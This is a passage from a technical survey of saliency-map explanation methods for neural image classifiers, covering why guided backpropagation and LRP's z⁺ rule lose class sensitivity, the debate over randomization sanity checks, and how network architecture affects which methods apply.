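The basic rule adds little to the methods already described, because it gives the same map as gradient times input in a network made of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf point out in *When Explanations Lie* (2020). The z⁺ rule is new, and researchers arrived at it in several ways. Bach and colleagues proposed a family of rules that multiply the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule. Excitation backpropagation also uses this rule, as does deep Taylor decomposition for layers that follow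 a ReLU. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) gives the most theoretical motivation of the three. Approximating the whole network with a single Taylor expansion is intractable, so the method uses a separate, simple expansion for each neuron.

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje) replaces derivatives with differences. It runs the network on the input and on a baseline, then divides the change in each unit's output by the change in that unit's input. For the unit ReLU(x − 10) with a baseline of 0 and x = 10.01, the output changes by 0.01 and the input by 10.01, so the ratio is about 0.001. Multiplying this by the change in x gives a score of 0.01, which matches the change in output, whereas gradient times input gave 10.01. DeepLIFT also tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight in a linear layer can turn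 one into the other. One weakness is that its scores can change when someone rewrites the network without changing its output.

### An early warning

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, asked whether the backward pass shows anything about the unit it starts from. The backward pass also uses the pooling switches and a record of which ReLUs were active, both saved from the forward pass. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept this saved information fixed and started the backward pass from the most active unit, then from another unit picked at random, then from a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, particularly when the pass started from a deep layer.

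This casts doubt on how Zeiler and Fergus used DeconvNet. To visualise a neuron, they searched a large collection for images that strongly activated it, then applied DeconvNet to those images. Such images already tend to show what the neuron responds to, so a backward pass that only redrew them would seem informative even if it carried no information about the neuron.

Mahendran and Vedaldi tried eight combinations of backward rules and found that applying a ReLU to the backward signal was necessary to recover the image's edges. They compared the saved information to the phase of a Fourier transform, which records how the waves that make up a picture are aligned. Replacing the strengths of the waves with random numbers while keeping the phase leaves the picture's outlines recognisable.

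Mahendran and Vedaldi reported that the plain gradient map was similarly insensitive to the chosen unit. But Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, and found that the distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. The disagreement may come from how the two groups measured change. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the maps by eye, and a gradient map can highlight the same object even when its individual values change completely.

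### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues explained these observations by analysing a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU, and a final layer that produces the class scores. Every weight is an independent random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. If $y_j$ is the j-th patch of the image, $w_i$ the i-th filter and $V_{ij}$ the final weight from that filter at that patch to the chosen class, then the signal that returns to the patch is

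$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_{ij})\; w_i\; \mathbb 1[w_i\cdot y_j>0]$$

For the gradient, h(V) is just V. For guided backpropagation, h(V) is max(0, V).

The filters that respond to a patch resemble it on average, even though they are random. Take the patch y = (1, 0) and the four filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a positive product with the patch, and their average is (1, 0), which is the patch itself. The same thing happens with Gaussian filters. Split a filter w into a part that points along y and a part at right angles to it. Whether the ReLU is active depends only on the part along y. The part at right angles is as likely to point one way as the other, so it averages out to zero. The part along y survives only when it is positive, so its average is positive too:

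$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbb 1[w\cdot y>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Each filter is then multiplied by h(V). Under the gradient rule, V is negative as often as it is positive, so the copies of the patch cancel and leave random noise. Under guided backpropagation, max(0, V) is never negative and has an average of c/√(2π). The copies therefore add up:

$$\mathbb E[g_j] = \frac{N c^2}{2\pi}\;\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

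This sum grows in proportion to N, while the random part grows only with the square root of N, so with enough filters the patch stands out from the noise. Putting all the patches back in place reproduces the photograph, except that dividing by ‖y‖ evens out differences in strength between patches. The result doesn't depend on the class, because choosing another class only substitutes another set of random final weights, whose positive parts have the same average.

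The number of filters needed depends on the size of the patch. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues calculate that roughly a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, the patch for each hidden unit is the whole image. Guided backpropagation produced only noise on a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller picture, the result was worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. The clean look of guided backpropagation therefore depends partly on the small filters of convolutional networks, regardless of what the network has learned.

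### Max pooling and trained networks

By the same calculation, DeconvNet should produce noise in this network, although it is known for producing recognisable pictures. It discards negative signals but ignores whether a filter was active, so it averages over all the filters, and that average is zero.

This is because DeconvNet's switches return signals only to the unit with the largest output in each pooling neighbourhood. Inactive units output 0, so that unit is usually active, and the result is nearly the same as guided backpropagation. The match isn't exact, because one unit still receives a signal when the whole neighbourhood is inactive, and an active unit can receive none if a neighbour is stronger. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors cause the odd texture in DeconvNet pictures. When they added a max-pooling layer to their random network, DeconvNet produced a recognisable cat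 instead of noise.

*Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) had already reported that DeconvNet pictures kept many of the image's edges when the network used max pooling but had no discernible structure when it used average pooling. The explanation also fits the trouble Springenberg and colleagues had with a network without pooling layers.

Making the network deeper changes little. On VGG-16 with random weights, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both reproduced fine details of the photograph, while the gradient produced noise. Training has a larger effect. Trained filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so a patch without an edge may excite none of them and vanish from the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches. Guided backpropagation therefore recovers only part of the image. The result looks like a drawing of the main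 object with some of the background missing, so it is easy to mistake for an explanation.

The mathematical argument is weaker for trained networks. It requires each unit in VGG-16's first fully connected layer to send back roughly the same picture, because any positive mixture of identical pictures gives the same picture. To support this, Nie and colleagues picked two units and showed that the histograms of their weights were very similar. But units with identical histograms can have their large weights in different places, so this doesn't establish that the pictures match.

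The experiments by Nie and colleagues are more convincing. With the trained convolutional layers in place, guided backpropagation gave almost the same map whether the fully connected layers above them were trained or random. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the maps from DeconvNet and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. So a guided backpropagation map shows which patches get through the trained convolutional layers, but contains very little information about how the network chose between a panda and a hat.

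Modified backpropagation tends to highlight contours, which can also mislead people about what a network uses. Sixt and colleagues mention an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues in which networks classified a cat-shaped figure with elephant skin as an elephant. Those networks relied on texture more than shape.

### Why the z⁺ rule loses the class

The z⁺ rule produces a different failure, which Sixt and colleagues traced to a fact about matrices. For a given image, the rule at each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z^+$ whose entries are the shares that the lower units receive. None of the entries is negative. With layers numbered from the input upwards, the map is

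$$r_0 = Z^+_1 Z^+_2 \cdots Z^+_n\, r_n$$

where $r_n$ encodes the class being explained. Multiplying many such matrices together usually gives something close to a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its columns point in the same direction. A rank-one matrix has the form cγᵀ, and multiplying it by any vector v gives (γ·v)c. The direction c is always the same, and v affects only the number in front. Software rescales a map before displaying it, so the viewer never sees that number, apart from a possible change of sign.

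A small matrix shows how quickly this happens:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^3=\begin{pmatrix}14&13\\13&14\end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine of the angle between the columns is 0.80 for A, 0.976 for A² and 0.997 for A³, where 1 means the same direction. If (1, 0) stands for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", their maps after one layer are (2, 1) and (1, 2), which highlight different pixels. After three layers they are (14, 13) and (13, 14), which would look almost identical on a heat map. Each multiplication by A triples what the two maps have in common and leaves their difference unchanged.

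Vectors without negative entries all lie in one corner of the space. Each column of a product A₁A₂ of non-negative matrices is a non-negative combination of the columns of A₁, so it lies between them. Further multiplications narrow the range of directions. Sixt and colleagues prove that this range shrinks to a single direction if the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The last condition matters because multiplying by the identity matrix, whose columns are at right angles, never brings the columns of a product closer together. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers for a similar reason. A 1 by 1 pixel filter never mixes positions, so directions converge separately at each position, and larger filters mix positions only gradually.

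With negative entries, columns can stay apart. The matrix

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

rotates every vector by 45 degrees and stretches it, so the columns of all its powers remain at right angles. But negative entries guarantee nothing. If the 1s in A become −1s, the cosine between the columns goes from −0.80 to −0.976 to −0.997. The columns end up pointing in opposite directions along one line, so the product still approaches rank one.

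The theorem concerns infinitely long products, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far real networks converge. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a deeper network with shortcuts between layers) and a six-layer network trained on small images. For 200 images, they replaced the backward signal at a late layer with random vectors, propagated these back under each rule and measured the cosine similarity between the results. The similarity reached at least 0.99 under most of the modified rules. In the six-layer network, the median for the z⁺ rule was within a millionth of 1.

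They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class using SSIM, a measure of image similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Methods that converged scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

| Rule | Negative values on the way back | Result in Sixt and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP (gradient times input) | Kept | No convergence |
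| z⁺ rule | Discarded | Among the fastest to converge |
| LRP with α = 2, β = 1 | Kept, with less weight than positive ones | Converges |
| LRP with α = 5, β = 4 | Kept, with nearly equal weight | Converges less on VGG-16, and the maps are noisier |
| DeepLIFT | Kept, and able to turn into positive ones | No convergence |
| DeepLIFT with the mixing removed | Kept apart from positive ones | Converges |

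The two DeepLIFT rows are the best evidence for the explanation. Sixt and colleagues changed only the step that lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, and DeepLIFT began to fail as they had predicted. Guided backpropagation also converged in these tests. Nie and colleagues' analysis explains that case, but the matrix argument doesn't cover it, because applying a ReLU to the backward signal is not multiplication by a fixed matrix.

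The maps for two classes may highlight the same pixels because both classes depend on them. An animal's face, for example, might be evidence for "cat" and against "dog". The two maps should then have opposite signs on the face, but the z⁺ rule discards the signs. Shared evidence also can't explain why a random vector, which stands for no class, leads to the same map.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that hardly anyone noticed because nobody had a correct map for comparison, so people could blame the network when a map looked strange. They also point out that the usual test pictures contain a single kind of object, so a map that always highlights the main object looks right.

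### Attempts to restore class sensitivity

Some researchers had noticed that LRP maps hardly changed with the class and proposed fixes. One of these, composite LRP, uses different rules in different parts of the network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which explains classifiers of tissue images, is a typical application. In the fully connected layer, it uses the basic rule with a small term that keeps the denominator away from zero, and in the convolutional layers, it uses an αβ rule.

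Using the basic rule in the fully connected layers helps to some extent, because it keeps negative values and so lets information about the class survive those layers. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that this information could then make whole regions of the map brighter or darker, but the signal began to converge once it reached the convolutional layers, and the fine detail within each region stayed the same. Coarse brightness may be enough to tell whether the network used the cat or the dog in a picture, but it can't show which features of the cat mattered. On ResNet-50 even the coarse improvement is doubtful. That network averages each of its last feature maps before a single fully connected layer, so every position receives the same signal on the way back, and the remaining convolutions are enough to cause considerable convergence over the whole image.

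Contrastive LRP computes one map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, scales each to sum to 1, and subtracts the second from the first. In the example with A³, the scaled maps for "cat" and "dog" are (14/27, 13/27) and (13/27, 14/27), and the difference is (1/27, −1/27). The class is visible again, but only in a small difference between two nearly equal maps, and each additional layer like A makes that difference about three times smaller. Contrastive excitation backpropagation introduces negative values only at the final fully connected layer. Sixt and colleagues accept that both methods make maps more sensitive to the class, but argue that the underlying convergence remains. They expect contrastive excitation backpropagation to become insensitive again in networks with more fully connected layers.

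Later versions of LRP handle transformers, the networks behind most current language models. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) adds rules for the attention layers, where the network multiplies activations by each other instead of by fixed weights. These rules propagate negative relevance, so the theorem about non-negative matrices doesn't apply. That removes one reason to distrust AttnLRP, but a method can keep negative values and still converge, as the αβ rules do. Sixt and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so their measurements don't show whether AttnLRP converges.

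### Uses for maps that ignore the class

A map that highlights the main object regardless of the class can still be used to locate that object. Mahendran and Vedaldi gave their maps to GrabCut, a program that cuts an object out of a picture given a rough indication of where it is. They tested this on 4,276 pictures, using a network trained only on class labels. The pictures covered 445 categories, 215 of which the network had been trained on. The overlap between the cut-out and the true object, as a share of their combined area, was 57.1% for the gradient map and 55.6% for their equivalent of guided backpropagation. A specialised method trained on marked object locations reached 57.3%. DeconvNet reached 48.3%, hardly better than the 46.3% they got by giving GrabCut the same blurry blob for every picture.

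Sixt and colleagues allow for another use of the z⁺ rule, which Böhle and colleagues had applied to brain scans to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease. Simple local features are enough to predict the disease, it affects the whole brain, and a scan contains no second object that could be confused with the first. A map that ignores the later layers may therefore do little harm. But it would not help a doctor who wanted to know why the network had chosen Alzheimer's over another form of dementia.

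## Whether a map depends on what the network learned

Guided backpropagation can redraw a photograph using a network with random weights, so its maps need not reflect anything the network learned. Researchers can check any saliency method for this fault by scrambling the network's weights and seeing whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this for several popular methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and concluded that some were unfit for explaining or debugging a model. Later work found faults in the experiments and their scoring, and only part of the conclusion holds up.

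### Scrambled weights and scrambled labels

A network stores what it learns in its weights. An explanation of the trained network must therefore depend on those weights, and replacing them with random numbers should change the explanation. For example, the gradient map of a linear model consists of the model's weights, so new weights give a new map.

A second test scrambles the training labels instead. Suppose someone shuffled the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans and trained a new network on the shuffled data. If the map for a scan stayed the same, the map could not have been explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

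A method has to pass these tests to count as an explanation, but passing proves little. A program that ignored the network and returned new random noise each time would pass, because no two of its maps would match. Sarpong and Commey also point out that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for its intended task.

### The 2018 experiments

For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues re-initialized the weights of an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input. At each stage, they computed new maps and compared them with the originals. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others trained. They repeated both procedures on smaller networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

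They compared maps by eye and with several measures, including SSIM and Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the ranking of pixels by score. They calculated the rank correlation once with signed scores and once with absolute values.

The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed as the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation did not change, however much of the network was randomized, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which is partly based on it. For a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, the guided backpropagation maps from the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

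The label test used networks trained to more than 95% accuracy on shuffled labels from the two smaller datasets. A network can only do this by memorizing the training pictures, so its accuracy on new ones was no better than guessing. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

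In the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, a bird was still recognizable after several stages of weight randomization, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

### Why the outline stays when the scores change

Both methods multiply a derivative by the input, or by its distance from the baseline. Let u and v be two unrelated random gradients. The two maps for an image x are xᵢuᵢ and xᵢvᵢ. Their signs agree half the time, so their correlation is about zero. Taking absolute values gives |xᵢ||uᵢ| and |xᵢ||vᵢ|, which share the factor |xᵢ|, so both maps are dark wherever the pixel values are near zero, and they look alike. The effect is strongest on MNIST, where the background is exactly zero and every such map shows the digit.

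Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They computed integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the final multiplication by the input. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half as high as with it. They also tested BERT, a language model, after training it to classify the sentiment of sentences. BERT's maps changed when the weights did, whether or not they included the multiplication. A word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores over the list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancelled, so no trace of the input remained.

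So integrated gradients does depend on the weights, but a heat map of absolute values can hide this. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, made the same objection in 2018, and Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) discuss it in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The sign separates evidence for a class from evidence against it, and a test that discards the sign discards the part of the map that changes most.

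Gupta and Arora (2019) proposed a remedy in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. They compute gradient times input for every class and compare the scores at each pixel. They keep a positive score for the chosen class only if it is the highest of any class, and a negative score only if it is the lowest. They set all other pixels to zero. In a random network every class is equally likely to have the highest or lowest score at a pixel, so with 1,000 classes only a pixel or two in every thousand keeps its score and the map is nearly blank.

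This method passes the weight test, but that doesn't show that it keeps the right pixels in a trained network. It removes a pixel that strongly supports "cat" from the map for "cat" if the pixel supports "lynx" slightly more. This is useful for explaining why the network chose "cat" over "lynx", but misleading if the reader wants to know what raised the score for "cat".

### The comparison with an edge detector

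An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It uses no network or training data, so it can't explain a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found striking similarities. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that had failed the weight test. Edges also tend to lie on the main object, so someone who expects an explanation can easily mistake them for one.

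To show how a network can produce edges without having learned anything, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter w, a ReLU and an output that adds up the results over the whole picture. Let a be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. In their notation, the gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

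This formula depends only on the pattern of active units around the pixel, not on the pixel's brightness. In an even region, that pattern is the same everywhere.

A single row of pixels is enough to see the result. Take the filter (−2, 1, 2), which multiplies a pixel's left neighbour by −2, the pixel itself by 1 and its right neighbour by 2. Apply it to a row that drops from bright to dark:

| | | | | | | |
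|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter output | 5 | 5 | −3 | −7 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit active | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

The row continues with the same values on both sides, and the gradient is 1 everywhere except at the four pixels around the drop. The filter's weights are arbitrary, so we can't infer anything about training from the edge. This filter would miss an edge from dark to bright, since all its units would stay active, but a network has many filters.

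Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that something similar happens in networks with many layers. This can't be the full explanation, because the gradient map of a deep random network looks like noise. A method's maps can also resemble the output of an edge detector and still depend on the network. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces such a method. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the regions it selected before and after complete randomization shared only 4.2% of their combined area.

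### A bug in the code

Sixt and colleagues repeated the weight test and got different maps for guided backpropagation. They traced the difference to a bug in the 2018 code that kept the maps for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers changed. The claim that guided backpropagation maps never change was therefore too strong.

The bug doesn't account for the whole failure. In Sixt and colleagues' own run on VGG-16, the guided backpropagation map stayed identical after they randomized the last layer, which produces the final classification. DeconvNet, the z⁺ rule and most other modified rules also failed, with SSIM close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had been randomized. DeepLIFT was the only modified rule they tested that passed. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z⁺ map but left it otherwise unchanged, so they also compared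 the original with the inverted map and kept the higher similarity.

### Whether the pictures were too easy

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task may have caused part of the failure. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond mostly to the digit too. The two maps would then match even if the method were accurate. ImageNet pictures, which usually show one centred object, may have the same problem.

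They express this as a problem of confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which pictures the test uses. Their corrected measure averages over tasks t:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

Here S(x; M) is the map for picture x and network M, $M_t$ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network.

They then designed tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, they joined two small ImageNet pictures from different groups of classes, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the picture from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 network on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. For this network, guided backpropagation and the gradient map highlighted only the espresso. For a random network and one without the fine-tuning, they highlighted both pictures. In another task, they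 added shapes to MNIST digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both methods highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But the results are shown only as example maps, without measured similarities. The corrected measure is also very lenient, because a difference on a single invented task can make it non-zero. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that the test may be too weak to tell methods apart.

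The results also fit the earlier explanation of guided backpropagation, in which the trained convolutional layers determine which patches appear in the map. If the baboon isn't useful for the task, those layers can learn to suppress it. Yona and Greenfeld didn't test whether the map changes with the class in a single network, the test on which guided backpropagation does worst.

### Noise gets the best score

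Binder and colleagues object to the scoring. SSIM multiplies two factors. One compares the average values of the two maps A and B, and the other compares their patterns:

$$s(A,B)=\frac{c+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{c+\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

where c is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and this factor is close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and covariances that are not negative, a random map with zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. In the weight test a low SSIM counts as good, so a method gets a better score by being noisier.

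In their 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues checked their measures by comparing gradient maps for 50 pictures with random noise, and the average SSIM was 0.00027. A method that produced noise would have scored almost perfectly. The gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so the gradient map had an advantage over smoother maps even before any weights were changed.

### Random layers don't erase everything

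The weight test also relies on the assumption that scrambling makes a network very different. Binder and colleagues show that this is only partly true when the scrambling starts at the top. The network is then f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which are still trained, and g is the random layers above. If φ doesn't respond to some part of the picture, such as a patch of lake, then f can't respond to it either, whatever g is. An accurate map should give the lake a score near zero both before and after the scrambling, which makes the two maps similar.

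Strong activations in φ also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit combines two equal-sized groups of units below it using random Gaussian weights, and the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. So the parts of the picture that activate φ most strongly will usually dominate the map, whatever the weights above φ are.

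Networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, change even less, because these connections carry activations past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values. An accurate explanation of the network should therefore have stayed much the same.

These arguments apply while some trained parts remain. They don't excuse a map that stays the same after complete randomization.

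Binder and colleagues began investigating because another kind of test had reversed the ranking. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how far the class probability fell. On three networks, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

Guided backpropagation could produce this result while ignoring the class. Most of these pictures contain one main object, and blurring it lowers the probability of the correct class, so a map that outlines the object can mark the right regions even if it doesn't reflect how the network chose its label. The result still shows that a map with a poor score on the weight test can be useful for locating important regions.

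Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model does. They recommend using the randomization test only to check whether the explanation changes at all, not to rank methods by how much it changes.

### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two new versions of the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture to reduce noise before comparing maps, and it randomizes the network from the bottom layer up. As expected, the gradient-based methods lost some of their advantage. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Unless the averaging left most of the noise, noise explains only about a tenth of the difference.

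The second version drops similarity altogether. It sorts a map's scores into bins, calculates the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises after complete randomization:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where e is the original map and ê the map for the random network. The idea is that an explanation of a random network should be more disordered. By this measure guided backpropagation ranks above the gradient, the opposite of the 2018 result.

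That reversal is weak evidence. A histogram ignores where the scores are, so moving every bright pixel would leave q at zero. A gradient map also starts out noisy, which may leave less room for its entropy to rise. In some settings LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below random scores, though by small margins. Hedström and colleagues also measured the tests' reliability on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test got 0.52 to 0.69, and the entropy version got 0.55 to 0.74.

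### Which verdicts hold

The maps from all ten methods in Hedström and colleagues' study changed to some degree when the weights did, so all ten methods pass the yes-or-no version of the test. The case against guided backpropagation now rests on a narrower finding, that its maps barely depend on the upper layers or on the chosen class. Nie and colleagues' analysis and experiments support this finding without relying on SSIM or the faulty code.

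The evidence that Grad-CAM passed is weaker than the 2018 summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were about as high as those of the two methods that failed. Smooth, blurry maps tend to resemble each other, so the high scores may come from another fault in the measure. If so, a low SSIM can't count in favour of the gradient map either.

| Method | Verdict in 2018 | Verdict after the later work |
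|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Passes | Passes, but noise improves its score |
| Grad-CAM | Passes | Passes or fails depending on the measure |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | Outline stays, signs change | Pass if the map keeps its signs |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails completely | Depends on the convolutional layers, but hardly on the layers above them or the class |

### Recent uses of the test

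The weight test is now routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity. Researchers run it in very different ways, though, so passes reported in different papers may not be comparable.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized only the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16. Maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after randomization, the same kind of insensitivity that Sixt and colleagues had found in older variants. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten randomly chosen layers and measures change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map whose signs had all flipped would count as unchanged. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, relies on a drop in the average size of the scores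 after randomization. This is weak evidence, because shrinking every score by the same factor would also lower the average without changing which tissue looked most important.

Some researchers have replaced SSIM in response to Binder and colleagues. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead uses the rank correlation of absolute values and a comparison of edge directions. This doesn't solve the problem, because Binder and colleagues extend their argument about noise to several other measures and consider absolute values especially misleading.

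*qZACH-ViT* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of measure matters. After randomization, the maps built into this medical image classifier still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, but the top tenth of the regions overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, it is 0.997 for (10, 11, 10) and (11, 10, 10), although their largest elements are in different positions. RISE, a black-box method that queries the model with randomly masked copies of the picture, also kept a cosine near 1. It uses only the model's outputs, so access to the architecture can't explain the high cosine. A random network probably gives nearly the same output for every masked copy, which makes the RISE map almost uniform.

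*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains forecasts from a weather model similar to Google DeepMind's GraphCast, addresses the outline problem directly. It compares the trained model's maps with those of five randomized versions. It also compares both sets of maps with the input itself, which can reveal a method that merely copies the weather data. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both did well, including on the 50 predictions with the largest errors.

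## How architecture changes the map

Randomization tests change a network's weights but not its architecture (the arrangement of its layers). Changing the architecture can also change a saliency map. Some methods run only on certain networks, and some give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Even a method with neither problem can work well on one architecture and badly on another.

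### Methods that run only on some networks

Most of the methods described so far date from when image classifiers were convolutional networks, which keep a grid of positions through most of their layers. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, self-attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights form an attention matrix A, in which each row belongs to one token and sums to 1. The original design, ViT, also has a class token that gathers information from the patches, and the output layer uses only that token.

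Attention rollout turns the attention matrices into a map. It starts from the identity matrix, $R_0 = I$, and computes

$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_l + I)\,R_{l-1}$$

for each layer l. The I inside the brackets accounts for the skip connection around the attention step. After the last layer, the class token's row of R gives one score per patch. The calculation never involves the output layer, so every class gets the same map, as Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) point out in *There is More to Attention*.

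| Method | What the network needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | ReLUs, and max pooling to supply the switches | Pictures from the higher layers lose their recognisable structure |
| Class activation mapping | Final feature maps that the network averages and feeds directly into the output layer | Someone has to change the network and retrain it |
| Grad-CAM | A layer whose values form a grid of positions | Someone has to arrange the tokens into a grid and choose a suitable layer |
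| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | A relevance rule for every type of layer | Someone has to derive new rules |
| Attention rollout | Attention matrices that cover all tokens, and a class token | The map is undefined |

To apply Grad-CAM to a ViT, users have to take the patch tokens from a point before the last layer's output. The output layer does not use the patch tokens that leave the last layer, so their derivatives are zero and Grad-CAM would give a blank map there.

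*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks, seven of which were transformer variants. Attention rollout and AttnLRP, the version of LRP for transformers, worked on only one of the seven, ViT-B/16. The other six have no class token for rollout, and the published AttnLRP software has no rules for their types of attention. The standard LRP code in Captum, a software library, ran on none of the eight. Researchers could derive the missing rules, but they might have to do so again for the next design. The gradient methods and the three black-box methods ran on every network.

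### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every input. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires a method to give identical attributions for any two such networks. They argue that attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, and that this definition doesn't refer to anything inside the network. A network with more weights than it needs may compute the same function under two different settings of those weights, and the random starting point may determine which setting training reaches. A method that violates the axiom could then give different scores for the two settings because of what *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) calls irrelevant aspects of a model.

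Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the axiom with two small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The network f subtracts 1 after the first ReLU, and g subtracts it before. The order matters inside the networks only when x₁ is below 1, and both outputs are 0 there, so the two functions are equal everywhere. Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the difference to divide between x₁ and x₂ is 1.

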